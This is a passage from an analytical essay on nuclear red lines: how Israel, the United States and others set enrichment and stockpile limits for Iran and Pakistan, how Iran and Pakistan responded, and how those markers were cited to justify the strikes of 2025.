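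Netanyahu's line drew partly on Barak's reasoning. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for 'red line' for action* reported that he had linked his timetable to the vulnerability of the targets. He turned that worry into a weight of uranium, which gave Iran a limit it could check and comply with. General Martin Dempsey, the most senior American military officer, doubted that Israel could do lasting damage to Iran's defended sites even then.

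Hymans and Gratias defend Obama's choice, arguing that it matched an existing rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nearly all its members from having nuclear weapons but lets them enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. Japan has held large amounts of weapons-usable material without building a weapon. "No nuclear weapons" also draws the line at a difference of kind, like Schelling's "no gas", so it doesn't require a debate over how many kilograms of enriched uranium to allow.

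Opponents of Obama's line replied that it would lead to action only when it was too late. Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president in 2012, drew his line at a "nuclear weapons capability", and 74 senators signed a letter to Obama that December in similar terms. Many people took the phrase to mean one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, but it doesn't specify any amount, and a government could stretch it to cover almost any country with an enrichment plant.

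Obama could be vague in 2012 because Iran was still some way from a bomb, as Brewer and Miller argued in *A Redline for Iran?* (2021). They estimated that Iran's breakout time was by then probably a month or less. Every president since George W. Bush had kept the military option open, they wrote, without having to think very concretely about what would trigger it.

### Whether to say it in public

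Herzog thought that Netanyahu had weakened his line by announcing it. Netanyahu publicly demanded that Obama adopt the Israeli position, which forced Obama to refuse publicly, so Iran could see that the two allies disagreed. Iran would also find it harder to give way to a public threat, because that would be humiliating. Herzog hoped that Israel and the United States would instead agree privately on several lines covering different parts of the programme.

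Singh argued, as Netanyahu did, that red lines would help diplomacy and prevent conflict. Their disagreement with Herzog depends partly on whom the red lines were meant to influence. A government can threaten Iran privately, but Israel also wanted to influence Washington and the European governments that were imposing sanctions. A private understanding with Washington could not have stiffened other countries' resolve, which some Israeli officials told Reuters was part of the purpose of years of talk about attacking Iran.

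Israel's earlier lines had not encouraged Iran to take this one seriously. JTA's *Israel's ever-shifting red lines, and what's missing from the Iran debate* summarises an article by Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar and former Pentagon official, who listed the limits that Israel had announced over two decades, including converting uranium into the form that centrifuges use and then producing low-enriched uranium. Each time Iran passed one, Israel "retreated to the next". Allison concluded that this had damaged Israel's credibility. His inference is reasonable, although a state that has retreated several times may still fight at the last line it can defend.

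### A stockpile or a test

Hymans and Gratias tried to settle Netanyahu and Obama's dispute by identifying the assumption behind each line. In their account, Netanyahu treated a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as practically a bomb, since Iran could build one without testing it. Obama assumed that Iran would test a device before relying on nuclear weapons. Hymans and Gratias therefore asked whether outsiders should judge a country's nuclear status by its stock of material or by whether it has exploded a bomb.

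They prefer the test, partly because people think of getting the bomb as a sudden change, which fits an explosion better than the gradual accumulation of uranium. A state that wants nuclear weapons to deter enemies needs those enemies to believe it has them, and a test gives them good reason to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also defines its five recognised nuclear powers as states that exploded a device before 1967. A test leaves less room for speculation, and a global network of sensors makes it very difficult to test in secret. They note that a country still has work to do after a test: India needed several months of engineering and another missile test after its 1998 nuclear tests before it was confident it had a usable weapon.

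This still leaves the possibility that Iran would copy Israel, which is widely believed to have built an arsenal without openly testing it. Hymans and Gratias answer the usual reasons for expecting that:

- Many analysts believed that untested arsenals had become normal since the Cold War. But India, Pakistan and North Korea had all tested, and South Africa and Libya had given up their programmes.
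- Iran had a reputation for secrecy. But it had given inspectors more access than Iraq had under Saddam Hussein, and nearly every country has kept its weapons project secret until the first test.
- Iranian leaders might have noticed how well secrecy had served Israel. Hymans and Gratias reply that the two countries' circumstances are too different for the comparison. They also compiled Iran's record of missile tests and found that it regularly tested new missiles before putting them into service.

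The missile record is weak evidence about nuclear tests. Iran could test a missile with modest political consequences, but a nuclear test would have risked war and ended whatever support Iran had in Moscow and Beijing. South Africa is also a more awkward example than it appears in their list. It had built six bombs without any confirmed test, and the world learned of them only in 1993, when South Africa's president announced that the country had dismantled them.

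Robert Gates, a former defence secretary under Bush and Obama, raised the main difficulty with waiting for a weapon. If Iran went to the threshold and claimed to have stopped, he asked, "how do you tell that they have not assembled?" Hymans and Gratias quote this remark, but they also cite Gates for the view that American intelligence would clearly see full preparations for a test. Their answer to him therefore depends on a forecast that Iran would not stop at an assembled but untested bomb. They admit that such forecasting is "an art, not a science".

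Iran's later conduct supports half of their case. It held more than one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 60 percent for about three years before the strikes of June 2025, and American intelligence still did not think it was producing weapons. So a state can have the material for a bomb for years without making one. As far as anyone has shown, Iran never got close enough to a weapon to reveal whether it would have tested one.

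The choice between the lines depends as much on how bad each mistake would be as on how likely it is. A government that waits for a test might face a country that already has several bombs, while one that attacks over a stockpile might start a war with a country that was not going to build any. Arms Control Wonk argued that the second mistake would also make the danger worse, since bombing would not end Iran's programme and might lead its leaders to revive a weapons effort they had put aside.

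### Iran stays under 240 kilograms

Iran kept enriching uranium to 20 percent after the speech, but it converted some of it into a solid oxide for reactor fuel. In February 2013 the IAEA counted 167 kg left in gas form, about 70 percent of the Israeli limit. Officials and analysts told Reuters that Iran was deliberately keeping its stock below the line. Netanyahu had forecast that Iran would complete the second stage in spring or summer, but several Israeli officials privately acknowledged that the date had slipped, perhaps indefinitely. One of them said, "The red line was never a deadline."

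Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, nevertheless said in 2013 that Iran had in effect crossed the line, which Netanyahu denied. The answer depended largely on whether converted uranium counted along with the gas. Iran's stock of 20 percent gas never passed 240 kg, but its total production at that level did around the end of 2012, months before the date Netanyahu had predicted, and the IAEA's February 2013 report put the total at about 280 kg. Ben Yishai was probably also counting total production when he wrote in September 2012 that Iran had amassed about 200 kg at 20 percent, because the stock of gas was still only 167 kg five months later.

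Both methods are defensible. Centrifuges cannot enrich oxide, so converting the gas lengthened the time Iran needed for a bomb, but Iran could have turned the oxide back into gas, given time. The ambiguity gave Iran more freedom to act, but Netanyahu also had a reason to prefer the lenient count, because agreeing with Yadlin would have obliged him either to attack or to show that his threat had been empty.

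Two experts who followed the line closely doubted that it was exact enough to start a war over. Gary Samore, Obama's former adviser on nuclear proliferation, told Reuters that nobody knew how much 20 percent uranium Iran needed for a bomb, since Iran had never tried the last step. He suggested "red zone" as a better term. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, said that nobody would decide between war and peace over a few kilograms, and he didn't think Israel knew where its real line was.

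An Israeli official worried that Iran could exploit such precision. Iran could build its stock to 230 or 240 kg, just short of a bomb's worth, produce the last few kilograms between the inspectors' weekly visits, and then move everything to a secret site. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, assessed that Iran could not divert its uranium and make enough weapon-grade material for a bomb without being detected. The two judgements do not quite conflict, because Clapper was describing the whole process of producing weapon-grade uranium, while the official feared losing track of the material at the start of it.

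### Whether the line worked

The best evidence that the line influenced Iran is that, for more than a year, Iran kept its stock of 20 percent enriched uranium gas below the limit while it had the centrifuges to exceed it. Iran was also adding centrifuges underground, where it could quickly increase production at 20 percent. It would have had little need for them if it wanted only reactor fuel. Iran seems to have been avoiding the limit while preparing to pass it if it chose.

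The timing suggests that Netanyahu does not deserve all the credit for limiting Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent. According to Arms Control Wonk, the stock had already shrunk slightly between May and August 2012 as Iran converted some of it into oxide. Netanyahu did not draw his line until the end of September, so his speech cannot have started the conversion, though Iran may have been responding to earlier Israeli threats.

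Iran also had other reasons. It had said from the beginning that the 20 percent uranium was for a research reactor in Tehran, which uses fuel made from oxide. Sanctions had cut its oil exports, and talks with the United States and five other powers resumed in February 2013. A larger stock would have endangered those talks regardless of what Netanyahu had said at the UN. The public evidence isn't enough to separate these motives. The line probably influenced how much gas Iran kept more than it influenced the decision to convert some of it.

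Fitzpatrick criticised Netanyahu for focusing on 20 percent enrichment, because Iran could make tactical adjustments and push the line back "as long as it wants" while it improved its centrifuges and added low-enriched uranium. A few months earlier, Herzog had similarly warned that a red line can imply permission to go as far as the line, and that Iran might feel immune from attack while it built new sites, fortified old ones, worked on plutonium and developed the means to make weapons.

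In October 2012, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran would need two to four months to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. Just before the interim deal of November 2013, its estimate was 1 to 1.6 months. The comparison is rough, since the Institute's assumptions may have changed. But Iran seems to have roughly halved its breakout time without ever holding 240 kg of the gas, even though Netanyahu had drawn his line to keep Iran from getting within a few weeks or months of a bomb's worth.

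Fitzpatrick did see one gain for Netanyahu, who had used the line to remind a world tired of Israeli threats that there was a concrete danger. The line also gave diplomats a specific stockpile to eliminate. Under the interim deal, Iran agreed to stop producing 20 percent uranium gas, dilute about half of what it had to 5 percent or less, and convert the rest to oxide. The stock that Netanyahu had threatened to go to war over was gone within months. He still condemned the deal, because Iran kept its centrifuges and could go on enriching to 5 percent.

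## How Pakistan and Iran responded to enrichment limits

Iran answered Netanyahu's 2012 line by keeping its stock of 20 percent gas under the limit and adding centrifuges, which the limit did not cover. A government that knows where an opponent's line lies can respond in several ways, and can combine them:

- It can stop below the line and trust that stopping will keep it safe.
- It can build up whatever the line leaves out, as Iran did with its centrifuges.
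- It can climb towards the line in stages and ask a price for coming down again.
- It can cross the line, openly or in secret, and see whether the punishment comes.

In the 1980s, Pakistan exceeded an American limit on enrichment while promising to respect it. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran raised its enrichment level to 60 percent and stockpiled uranium at that level, but did not enrich further.

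### The five percent ceiling for Pakistan

The Carter administration suspended aid to Pakistan in 1979 after discovering its enrichment plant at Kahuta, which IAEA inspectors did not visit. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, became the channel for American help to the Afghan resistance. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), a collection of declassified documents, describes how the Reagan administration and Congress then agreed on a five-year waiver that let aid resume.

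At a meeting in December 1982, Reagan told Zia that American security assistance would end if Pakistan assembled or tested a nuclear device, passed on the technology, violated international safeguards, or extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel without safeguards. The list was incomplete in Altman's terms because it left out enrichment, so Pakistan could have made weapon-grade uranium at Kahuta without crossing any of these lines.

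In the summer of 1984, Zia told the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, roughly the level of power-reactor fuel. A Pakistani diplomatic note left the figure out, so American officials wanted Zia to put it in writing. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) includes papers from their internal debate.

US agencies disagreed on what to threaten if Pakistan exceeded the enrichment limit. The Pentagon wanted to warn Zia of the "gravest impact", while Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to say that aid would end. Adelman told Reagan that vaguer language might lead Zia to expect continued aid while Pakistan stockpiled nuclear weapons, when in fact Congress would cut it off.

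Reagan wrote to Zia on 12 September 1984. He thanked him for the assurance and said that enrichment above 5 percent would have the same significance as the acts they had discussed in 1982, and the same implications for the security relationship. The letter did not state the penalty, so Zia had to recall what Reagan had attached to those acts. An American note in May had spelled it out, but the talking points drafted for Hinton, who was to deliver the letter, mentioned no penalty.

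Zia replied in November that Pakistan had no intention of making or exploding a nuclear device, and that its enrichment was for research and fuel. He did not mention 5 percent. He added that India had rejected his proposals for mutual inspections and that he had misgivings about "unilateral gestures".

Officials in Washington also got the ceiling wrong. Two members of the National Security Council staff wrote to their chief about a limit of 3 percent. Michael Armacost, the third-ranking official at the State Department, thought that an earlier "3%" commitment had left the United States in good shape. In late October, after a leak, American newspapers had written about Reagan's letter, but no inspectors were publishing readings from Kahuta that might have kept the right figure familiar.

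### What Washington knew and why it did not punish

By June 1986 the American government knew that Pakistan had exceeded the enrichment limit. In the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), Adelman told the White House that Pakistan had broken its pledge, that Zia had lied when the Americans confronted him with the evidence, and that production had continued since. He judged that Pakistan had made enough highly enriched uranium for one or more bombs.

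The next month Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, visited Washington and told the press that Pakistan remained committed to the 5 percent limit, according to the State Department's *Visit of Pakistani Primin Mohammad Khan Junejo to Washington* (1986). In August 1987 Armacost told Zia that enrichment at Kahuta had exceeded 90 percent. Zia laughed off the charge, said the Americans would have to accept his word, and agreed to a meeting at which officials would confirm the 5 percent level.

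Zia could answer like this because the evidence came from American intelligence. When Congressman Stephen Solarz asked for independent verification in 1986, Pakistani officials refused it as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Inspectors at Kahuta would have made the denials harder to sustain, but Washington already believed most of what they would have reported, and it failed to enforce this line for other reasons.

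The main obstacle to enforcing American limits on Pakistan's enrichment was the war in Afghanistan. In August 1984 US officials described a "stark choice" between accepting Pakistan's nuclear work and ending the security relationship, and thought that either would be a serious defeat. A year later the CIA concluded that if Washington cut aid, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and intensify his weapons work. Cutting aid would therefore have hurt the United States in Afghanistan and might also have brought the Pakistani bomb closer.

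The penalty was also too large to use. Republican congressman James Leach said in 1987 that a law requiring an aid cut-off put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was almost inevitable. Schelling's graduated punishments were meant to avoid this problem, and Adelman had proposed something similar. He wanted Reagan to halt all action on military sales while the government reviewed its policy, and he predicted that Zia would stop producing highly enriched uranium, partly because Pakistan already had some bomb-grade material. Even if he was right, Pakistan would have kept the material it had already made. Adelman also assumed that nobody would want to end aid altogether, and conceded that Washington might have to back down if Zia refused.

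Reagan made two legal decisions that kept the aid going. Congress had required him to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. American officials had defined possession to include having all the elements for quick assembly, and Adelman had written in 1986 that it was unclear how his agency could support another certificate. Reagan signed one in December 1987. A US jury then convicted a Pakistani buyer, Arshad Pervez, over a scheme to export nuclear-related materials. In January 1988 the White House invoked the law against such smuggling but waived its penalty.

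The White House said at the time that Pakistan continued to honour "crucial nonproliferation criteria". Pakistan had not tested a bomb, but those criteria almost certainly did not include the 5 percent ceiling. The United States cut off military aid in October 1990, after Soviet troops left Afghanistan, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Pakistan had more reason to fear an attack from India, and that danger did not depend on whether Pakistan enriched uranium beyond 5 percent. In the summer of 1984 an American intelligence officer said a pre-emptive Indian strike was possible in the near term. Hinton's talking points included an offer of American help in deterring India if Pakistan moved towards accepting safeguards on its nuclear sites. India did not attack, and Pakistan did not accept the safeguards.

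### Iran climbs to 60 percent and stops

Iran raised its enrichment level openly. In April 2021, a few days after talks on reviving the 2015 agreement began in Vienna, sabotage cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and told the IAEA two days later that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent. The sabotage explains the timing better than the level, because Khamenei had already mentioned 60 percent that February. Iran was responding to an attack, but the decision also gave it more leverage in the talks, and it could still threaten to go to 90 percent.

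In 2023, Israel treated 60 percent as a ceiling for Iran's enrichment. That January it held a four-day exercise with the United States that involved about 140 aircraft. USIP's *Israel* quotes Israel's military chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, as saying the exercise sent "a very clear message to Iran". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), a senior Israeli official said in March that Israel had told Washington and several European governments that enrichment above 60 percent could trigger an Israeli strike.

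In the same interview, relayed by Israel National News, the official said Israel had not chosen 90 percent because Israeli officials thought Iran would take that line as permission to accumulate uranium enriched to just below that level. They also did not want to declare a line publicly, as Netanyahu had in 2012, but they believed the message had reached Tehran.

The evidence for this ceiling comes from one anonymous official, who had an interest in making the threat known. Saying that a strike "could" follow also committed Israel to little. Still, the ceiling was easy for Iran to understand and obey, since Iran was already enriching to 60 percent and could comply by staying at that level. The official clarified that Israel did not consider the particles enriched to about 84 percent, found at Fordow that January, meaningful, because Iran had not accumulated any uranium at that level.

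Iran seems to have kept to the 60 percent ceiling for as long as inspectors could check. In August 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran had so far decided not to go above 60 percent, though it was gaining experience with different machines and set-ups. We cannot tell how much the Israeli threat contributed, since Iran had already stayed at 60 percent for almost two years before Israel made it.

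### How the level stayed fixed while the quantity grew

Israel had worried that Iran would stockpile uranium just below a line at 90 percent, and Iran did so below the line at 60 percent. The Algemeiner's *Israel Threatens Military Strike if Iran Enriches Uranium Above 60 Percent* (2023) gives the stock in February 2023, just before the Israeli message became public, as 87.5 kg, about two significant quantities. The table shows its growth from then until the bombing, with monthly rates calculated from the IAEA's figures.

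| Period | Stock of uranium at up to 60 percent | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to October 2024 | 87.5 to 182 kg | 5 kg |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | 182 to 275 kg | 27 kg |
| February to May 2025 | 275 to 408.6 kg | 41 kg |
| May to 13 June 2025 | 408.6 to 440.9 kg | 36 kg |

In the spring of 2025, Iran was adding about one bomb's worth of 60 percent enriched uranium (41.7 kg, or one significant quantity) to its stockpile each month, without enriching past that level.

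The Israeli line did not match the danger. Making one bomb's worth of 90 percent uranium, which takes about 5,360 SWU of work, would have crossed it. By Goldston's figures, Iran put ten times as much work into its stock of 60 percent uranium without crossing it. The 2015 agreement had capped the amount of enriched uranium, the number of centrifuges and the enrichment level, so Iran could not offset a limit on one by increasing another.

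Western governments tried to limit how much 60 percent uranium Iran had, but separately and without a public number. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) describes an understanding in mid-2023 under which Iran slowed its accumulation of this uranium and halted attacks on American forces by groups it supported. Washington eased off on Iranian oil sanctions. Eric Brewer, a former US National Security Council official, reconstructs these exchanges from public statements, press reports and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials.

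Iran resumed faster production that November, just after an IAEA board meeting ended without censuring it. In early 2024, after private Western warnings about the stockpile, Iran diluted some of the uranium. This was the first time it had reduced the stock, but the amount was too small to affect breakout time. After the board censured it in November 2024, Iran announced the increase that produced the steep growth in the table.

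Iran adjusted the quantity of enriched uranium to suit its bargaining, but after 2021 it never did this with the enrichment level. One likely reason is that everybody could recognise a move from 60 to 90 percent, whereas no one had tied a threat to a particular weight of 60 percent uranium. Western officials had told Iran that they were prepared to take more serious action over the stockpile, but had not said what it would be.

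### Whether the threshold protected Iran

People often call a country in Iran's position a *threshold state*, because it could build a nuclear weapon quickly but has not done so. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, defines a threshold state as one that could have at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one.

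Whether Iran met this definition depends on how long weaponization would have taken. Before the June 2025 strikes, the American estimate was three to six months for the material and the bomb together, which would put Iran at the threshold. The State Department's 2022 estimate of about a year for the weapon would leave it short. Levite and Dalton note that outsiders usually measure only the nuclear material, though a working arsenal also needs a weapon design, a means of delivery, military procedures and a strategy.

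Levite and Dalton reviewed cases since the 1950s to find out why states approach the threshold and what they gain. They found several attractions:

- It is legal, or at least not clearly illegal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its non-nuclear members to manufacture nuclear weapons but does not define manufacture.
- It puts off a hard decision. Leaders can satisfy those at home who want the bomb and those who oppose it, and can still go either way.
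- It can bring rewards for stopping. In the 1950s Sweden obtained civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of American protection.
- It may discourage attack, since an attacker has to consider that the victim might respond by building the bomb.

Levite and Dalton also found that few of the states that explored nuclear weapons chose to remain at the threshold. Some accepted security guarantees instead, some decided that the drawbacks of staying there outweighed the benefits, and some faced opposition at home. They say that none of these explanations can be conclusively proven. The states in their study that bargained successfully were mostly ones that the United States wanted as friends and could offer protection in return for restraint. Iran could hardly ask for the same from a government it regarded as its main enemy, so these cases are a poor guide to what it could gain.

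They conclude that the way Iran's leaders managed the threshold did not spare them from attack. Those leaders might reasonably decide that stopping short of a bomb had left them exposed, especially compared with North Korea.

Brewer finds that Iran's nuclear threshold status first helped it and then hurt it between October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, and January 2025. In the early months, Washington talked its European allies out of censuring Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. American forces also held back at first when Iran-backed groups attacked them, though Brewer attributes much of this restraint to a wider American effort to avoid a regional war. In January 2024 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence without building weapons.

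In April Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the commander responsible for guarding its nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them would lead Iran to reconsider its nuclear doctrine. Israel hit air defences that protected a nuclear site, but not the site itself. Iranian officials may have thought the warning had worked.

Israel then crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and in October destroyed Iran's best air defences and much of its capacity to make missile fuel. Brewer points out that Iranian officials made far fewer nuclear threats that autumn, although the danger of attack was greater than in the spring. He infers that they had come to think such threats invited attack. Meanwhile, American and Israeli intelligence noticed that Iranian scientists were quietly doing computer modelling and metallurgical research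 that could shorten the time needed to build a bomb.

Brewer presents this as a test of a theory by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who argued that the ability to build a bomb can deter an attack if the state can make the material, has a great deal at stake, and does not have a programme clearly meant for weapons. Brewer judges that Iran met all three conditions, yet Israel and the United States bombed it. The third condition is the least certain, since a government that sees a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent alongside secret weapons research may no longer care whether the order to build a bomb has been given.

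Tristan Volpe, whom Brewer also discusses, explains the failure better. A state that can only just produce bomb material can believably threaten to go further and believably promise not to. Once it is much closer to a bomb, its threat becomes easier to believe but its promise becomes harder to believe. As with Schelling's threats, the promise matters as much as the threat. By 2025 Israel had little reason to think that Iran would refrain from building a bomb if left alone.

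Brewer persuasively describes how Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew, but one case cannot show that the capability caused the danger. Iran lost its allies and air defences in the same months that its stock grew, and an American president who allowed an Israeli strike replaced one who had opposed it. Brewer thinks American opposition, more than fear of an Iranian bomb, kept Israel from hitting the main nuclear sites in 2024. His account of what Iranian leaders believed also relies heavily on their public remarks, which they had reasons to slant.

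The enrichment level does not explain the timing either, since Iran was enriching to 60 percent both when Israel held back in 2024 and when it attacked in 2025. Iran knew from the ceiling what might bring a strike, but as far as the reports show, Israel never promised that staying below the ceiling would prevent one.

Pakistan enriched uranium past 90 percent and kept its American aid because the United States needed Zia. Iran stayed under that ceiling and was bombed when Israel and the United States had come to think the consequences of attacking would be tolerable. After the June 2025 strikes, Israel and the United States lowered the limit. In February 2026, according to Axios' *Trump's Iran options* (2026), Iran was not enriching uranium at all, and the two countries were saying they would strike again if it resumed.

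## How the markers were used to justify air strikes

Israel bombed two nuclear reactors before it bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and both times the marker that mattered was the day a reactor is loaded with fuel. Unlike enrichment levels, this marker corresponds to a sharp physical change. Bombing a new reactor without fuel destroys a building, but bombing one that has run can also spread radioactive material over people living downwind.

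On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had been building for Iraq near Baghdad. The Israeli government explained the next day that the reactor would have started up in July or September, and that an attack after that would have exposed Baghdad to fallout. The start-up date gave Israel a deadline, but Iraq had no way to avoid an attack, because Israel had not offered to leave the reactor alone if Iraq kept it empty. Opponents of the prime minister, Menachem Begin, accused him of timing the raid to win the election on 30 June.

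The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487. The United States held at the time that having the means to harm or even destroy another state was not in itself "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force", according to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, written by a lawyer who has helped draft American letters to the Council on the use of force. Iran cited the same resolution in June 2025, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025).

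On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. American intelligence officials later described it as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help, and the IAEA judged in 2011 that it very likely was a reactor. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it because US intelligence agencies could not confirm a weapons programme. Israel again wanted to strike before the reactor started up, but this time it did not admit to the attack until 2018. So the fuelling date could influence Israeli planners even when they were not using it to justify a strike publicly. With Iran it is harder to separate leaders' reasons for striking from their public justifications, because they had been quoting enrichment and breakout figures for years.

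### The demand for zero enrichment

In March 2025 Donald Trump wrote to Khamenei proposing talks and giving Iran about two months to reach a deal. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested in mid-April that Iran could keep enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, the cap in the 2015 agreement. A day later he said Iran had to eliminate its enrichment programme. By May he was calling enrichment a red line and ruling out even 1 percent.

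Schelling's "no gas" argument supports a limit of zero. But Iran was already enriching uranium when Witkoff announced that limit, so it was immediately in breach. The threat was compellence, and Iran could satisfy it only by giving up enrichment, which it claimed as a right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A limit of zero also gave Iran less reason to come down from 60 percent to 5, since it would still have been over the limit. Khamenei rejected the demand in early June.

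On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The main issue was uranium traces at undeclared sites, not the enrichment level. Trump had given Iran a 60-day ultimatum, and he counted 13 June as day 61. Israel attacked that day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators planned to meet in Oman. L'Orient Today reported that Israel hit more than 100 Iranian sites that day, including missile factories and command posts as well as nuclear facilities.

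Israel must have prepared the operation long before the board voted. Netanyahu said that month that he had ordered his forces in November 2024, soon after Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, to prepare to destroy the nuclear programme. He said he had first planned the attack for April.

### What leaders cited in June 2025

When Netanyahu announced the attack, he said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs. This matches the IAEA's figures for May, which came to 9.8 significant quantities. He also said that Iran had recently taken new steps to turn the uranium into a weapon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* quotes his estimate of how long a finished weapon would take: "It could be a year", or perhaps only a few months.

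The official American estimate of breakout time was then less than a week. Netanyahu instead cited the longer estimate of the time needed to build a bomb, which made sense because he was accusing Iran of weapons work. In 2012, however, he had argued for a red line on enrichment because intelligence services might never find the workshop where Iran made a detonator. His case in 2025 depended on Israeli intelligence having detected such work.

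Israel's formal justification relied on the same claim. Danon and Sa'ar (2025) told the Security Council in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* that "reliable intelligence" showed Iran had greatly accelerated secret efforts to develop nuclear weapons. They added that Iran was rapidly producing highly enriched uranium, but gave no enrichment level, stockpile size or breakout time. They also cited the IAEA board's finding, Iran's support for armed groups, and its plan to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. They wrote that Israel had acted in the "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons.

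On 22 June American bombers and missiles hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) gave the same aim and claimed that the United States was defending Israel. It mentioned an enrichment limit only once, in complaining that Iran would not stop enriching "beyond the threshold needed for peaceful, civilian power generation".

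The United States had spent the spring demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium entirely, but it then told the Security Council that Iran's offence was enriching above the level of power-station fuel, roughly 5 percent. This complaint was easier to defend, because many countries that enrich or buy uranium could agree that Iran's 60 percent enrichment was too high, while few would have agreed that all enrichment was an offence.

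American intelligence supported the alarm about uranium but not the claim that Iran was building a bomb. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, but that Iran was not building one and Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Kruse told Congress much the same in May. On 17 June, when a reporter reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said he did not care what she had said and that Iran had been very close to a bomb.

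Two days later his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Iran needed only Khamenei's decision and a couple of weeks to complete a weapon. A couple of weeks is close to the breakout estimate for the material, but far shorter than the agencies' estimate of three to six months to produce the material and build the bomb.

In July 2024 American agencies dropped their standard statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed to produce a testable device. Brewer reports that in late 2024 or early 2025 Iran began exploring ways to make a crude device, presumably because this would be quicker. But he finds that American and Israeli agencies agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb.

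| Statement | What it contains on uranium | On weapon work | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu, 13 June 2025 | Enough for nine bombs | New steps towards a weapon, possibly within a year | Ballistic missiles |
| Israel's letter, 17 June 2025 | Rapid production, without a figure | Accelerated secret work | IAEA finding, missiles, armed groups |
| US letter, 27 June 2025 | Enrichment above the level for power stations | Potential development of a weapon | Defence of Israel, past Iranian attacks |
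| US letter, 10 March 2026 | No figure or level | Efforts to rebuild the nuclear programme | Missile production, shipping, past Iranian attacks |

Netanyahu told the public how many bombs Iran could make from its uranium, but his government left that number out of its legal case. Television viewers can grasp such a number at once. A foreign minister writing to the Security Council has to show that his country faced an attack, and the amount of uranium Iran held does little to show that.

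### Which declared line Iran had crossed

| Line | Had Iran crossed it by 13 June 2025? |
|---|---|
| Netanyahu, 2012: a bomb's worth of uranium at 20 percent | Yes, by 2022 at the latest |
| Obama, 2012: a nuclear weapon | No, according to American intelligence |
| Israel's private message, 2023: enrichment above 60 percent | No, apart from the particles of 2023 |
| Witkoff, spring 2025: any enrichment | Yes, before he declared it |

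Iran had passed Netanyahu's old line years earlier without Israel attacking, and Danon and Sa’ar did not mention that line. Iran's 184.1 kg of uranium enriched to up to 20 percent was equivalent to about 272 kg of gas, more than the 240 kg limit that Israeli officials had given, and Iran also had uranium enriched to 60 percent.

Iran had not crossed the red line that Israel had communicated most recently, since the IAEA reported no stock above 60 percent. Israel attacked anyway, so obeying the line did not keep Iran safe. Israel might answer that this line was only one of several triggers for an attack, and that secret weapons work was another. That is a fair reading, since Israel had never promised to hold back if Iran complied. But outsiders could not check whether Iran had crossed a line on weapons work, which made that line unverifiable in Altman's terms.

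The only line that clearly separated June 2025 from earlier years was Witkoff's demand for zero enrichment together with Trump's deadline, both set that spring. Iran was already enriching uranium when the United States made that demand, so its being over the line didn't show that the danger had grown.

The idea of a threshold state made the markers even less clear. Levite and Dalton quote the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, saying that a country enriching to 60 percent is "in essence a threshold nuclear weapon state". Under their own definition, enrichment alone would not settle whether a country is a threshold state, and they note that analysts have no agreed way to measure the threshold. Rubio's description made an enrichment level that Iran had openly announced in 2021 sound like a line it had crossed.

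Iranian diplomats also spoke of red lines, telling the Security Council after the first strikes that Israel had "crossed every red line". Iranian officials had hinted in 2024 that Iran might respond to such strikes by building a bomb, but as far as is publicly known, it did not.

### The war that began in February 2026

By early 2026 neither side could cite a current figure for Iran's stock of enriched uranium, because the IAEA's last estimate was more than eight months old and inspectors could not enter the bombed plants. Shortly before the war Rubio said that Iran was "not enriching right now" but was trying to become able to. By Washington's own account, then, Iran was meeting the demand for zero enrichment that it had rejected the previous year, though only because the bombing had wrecked its plants.

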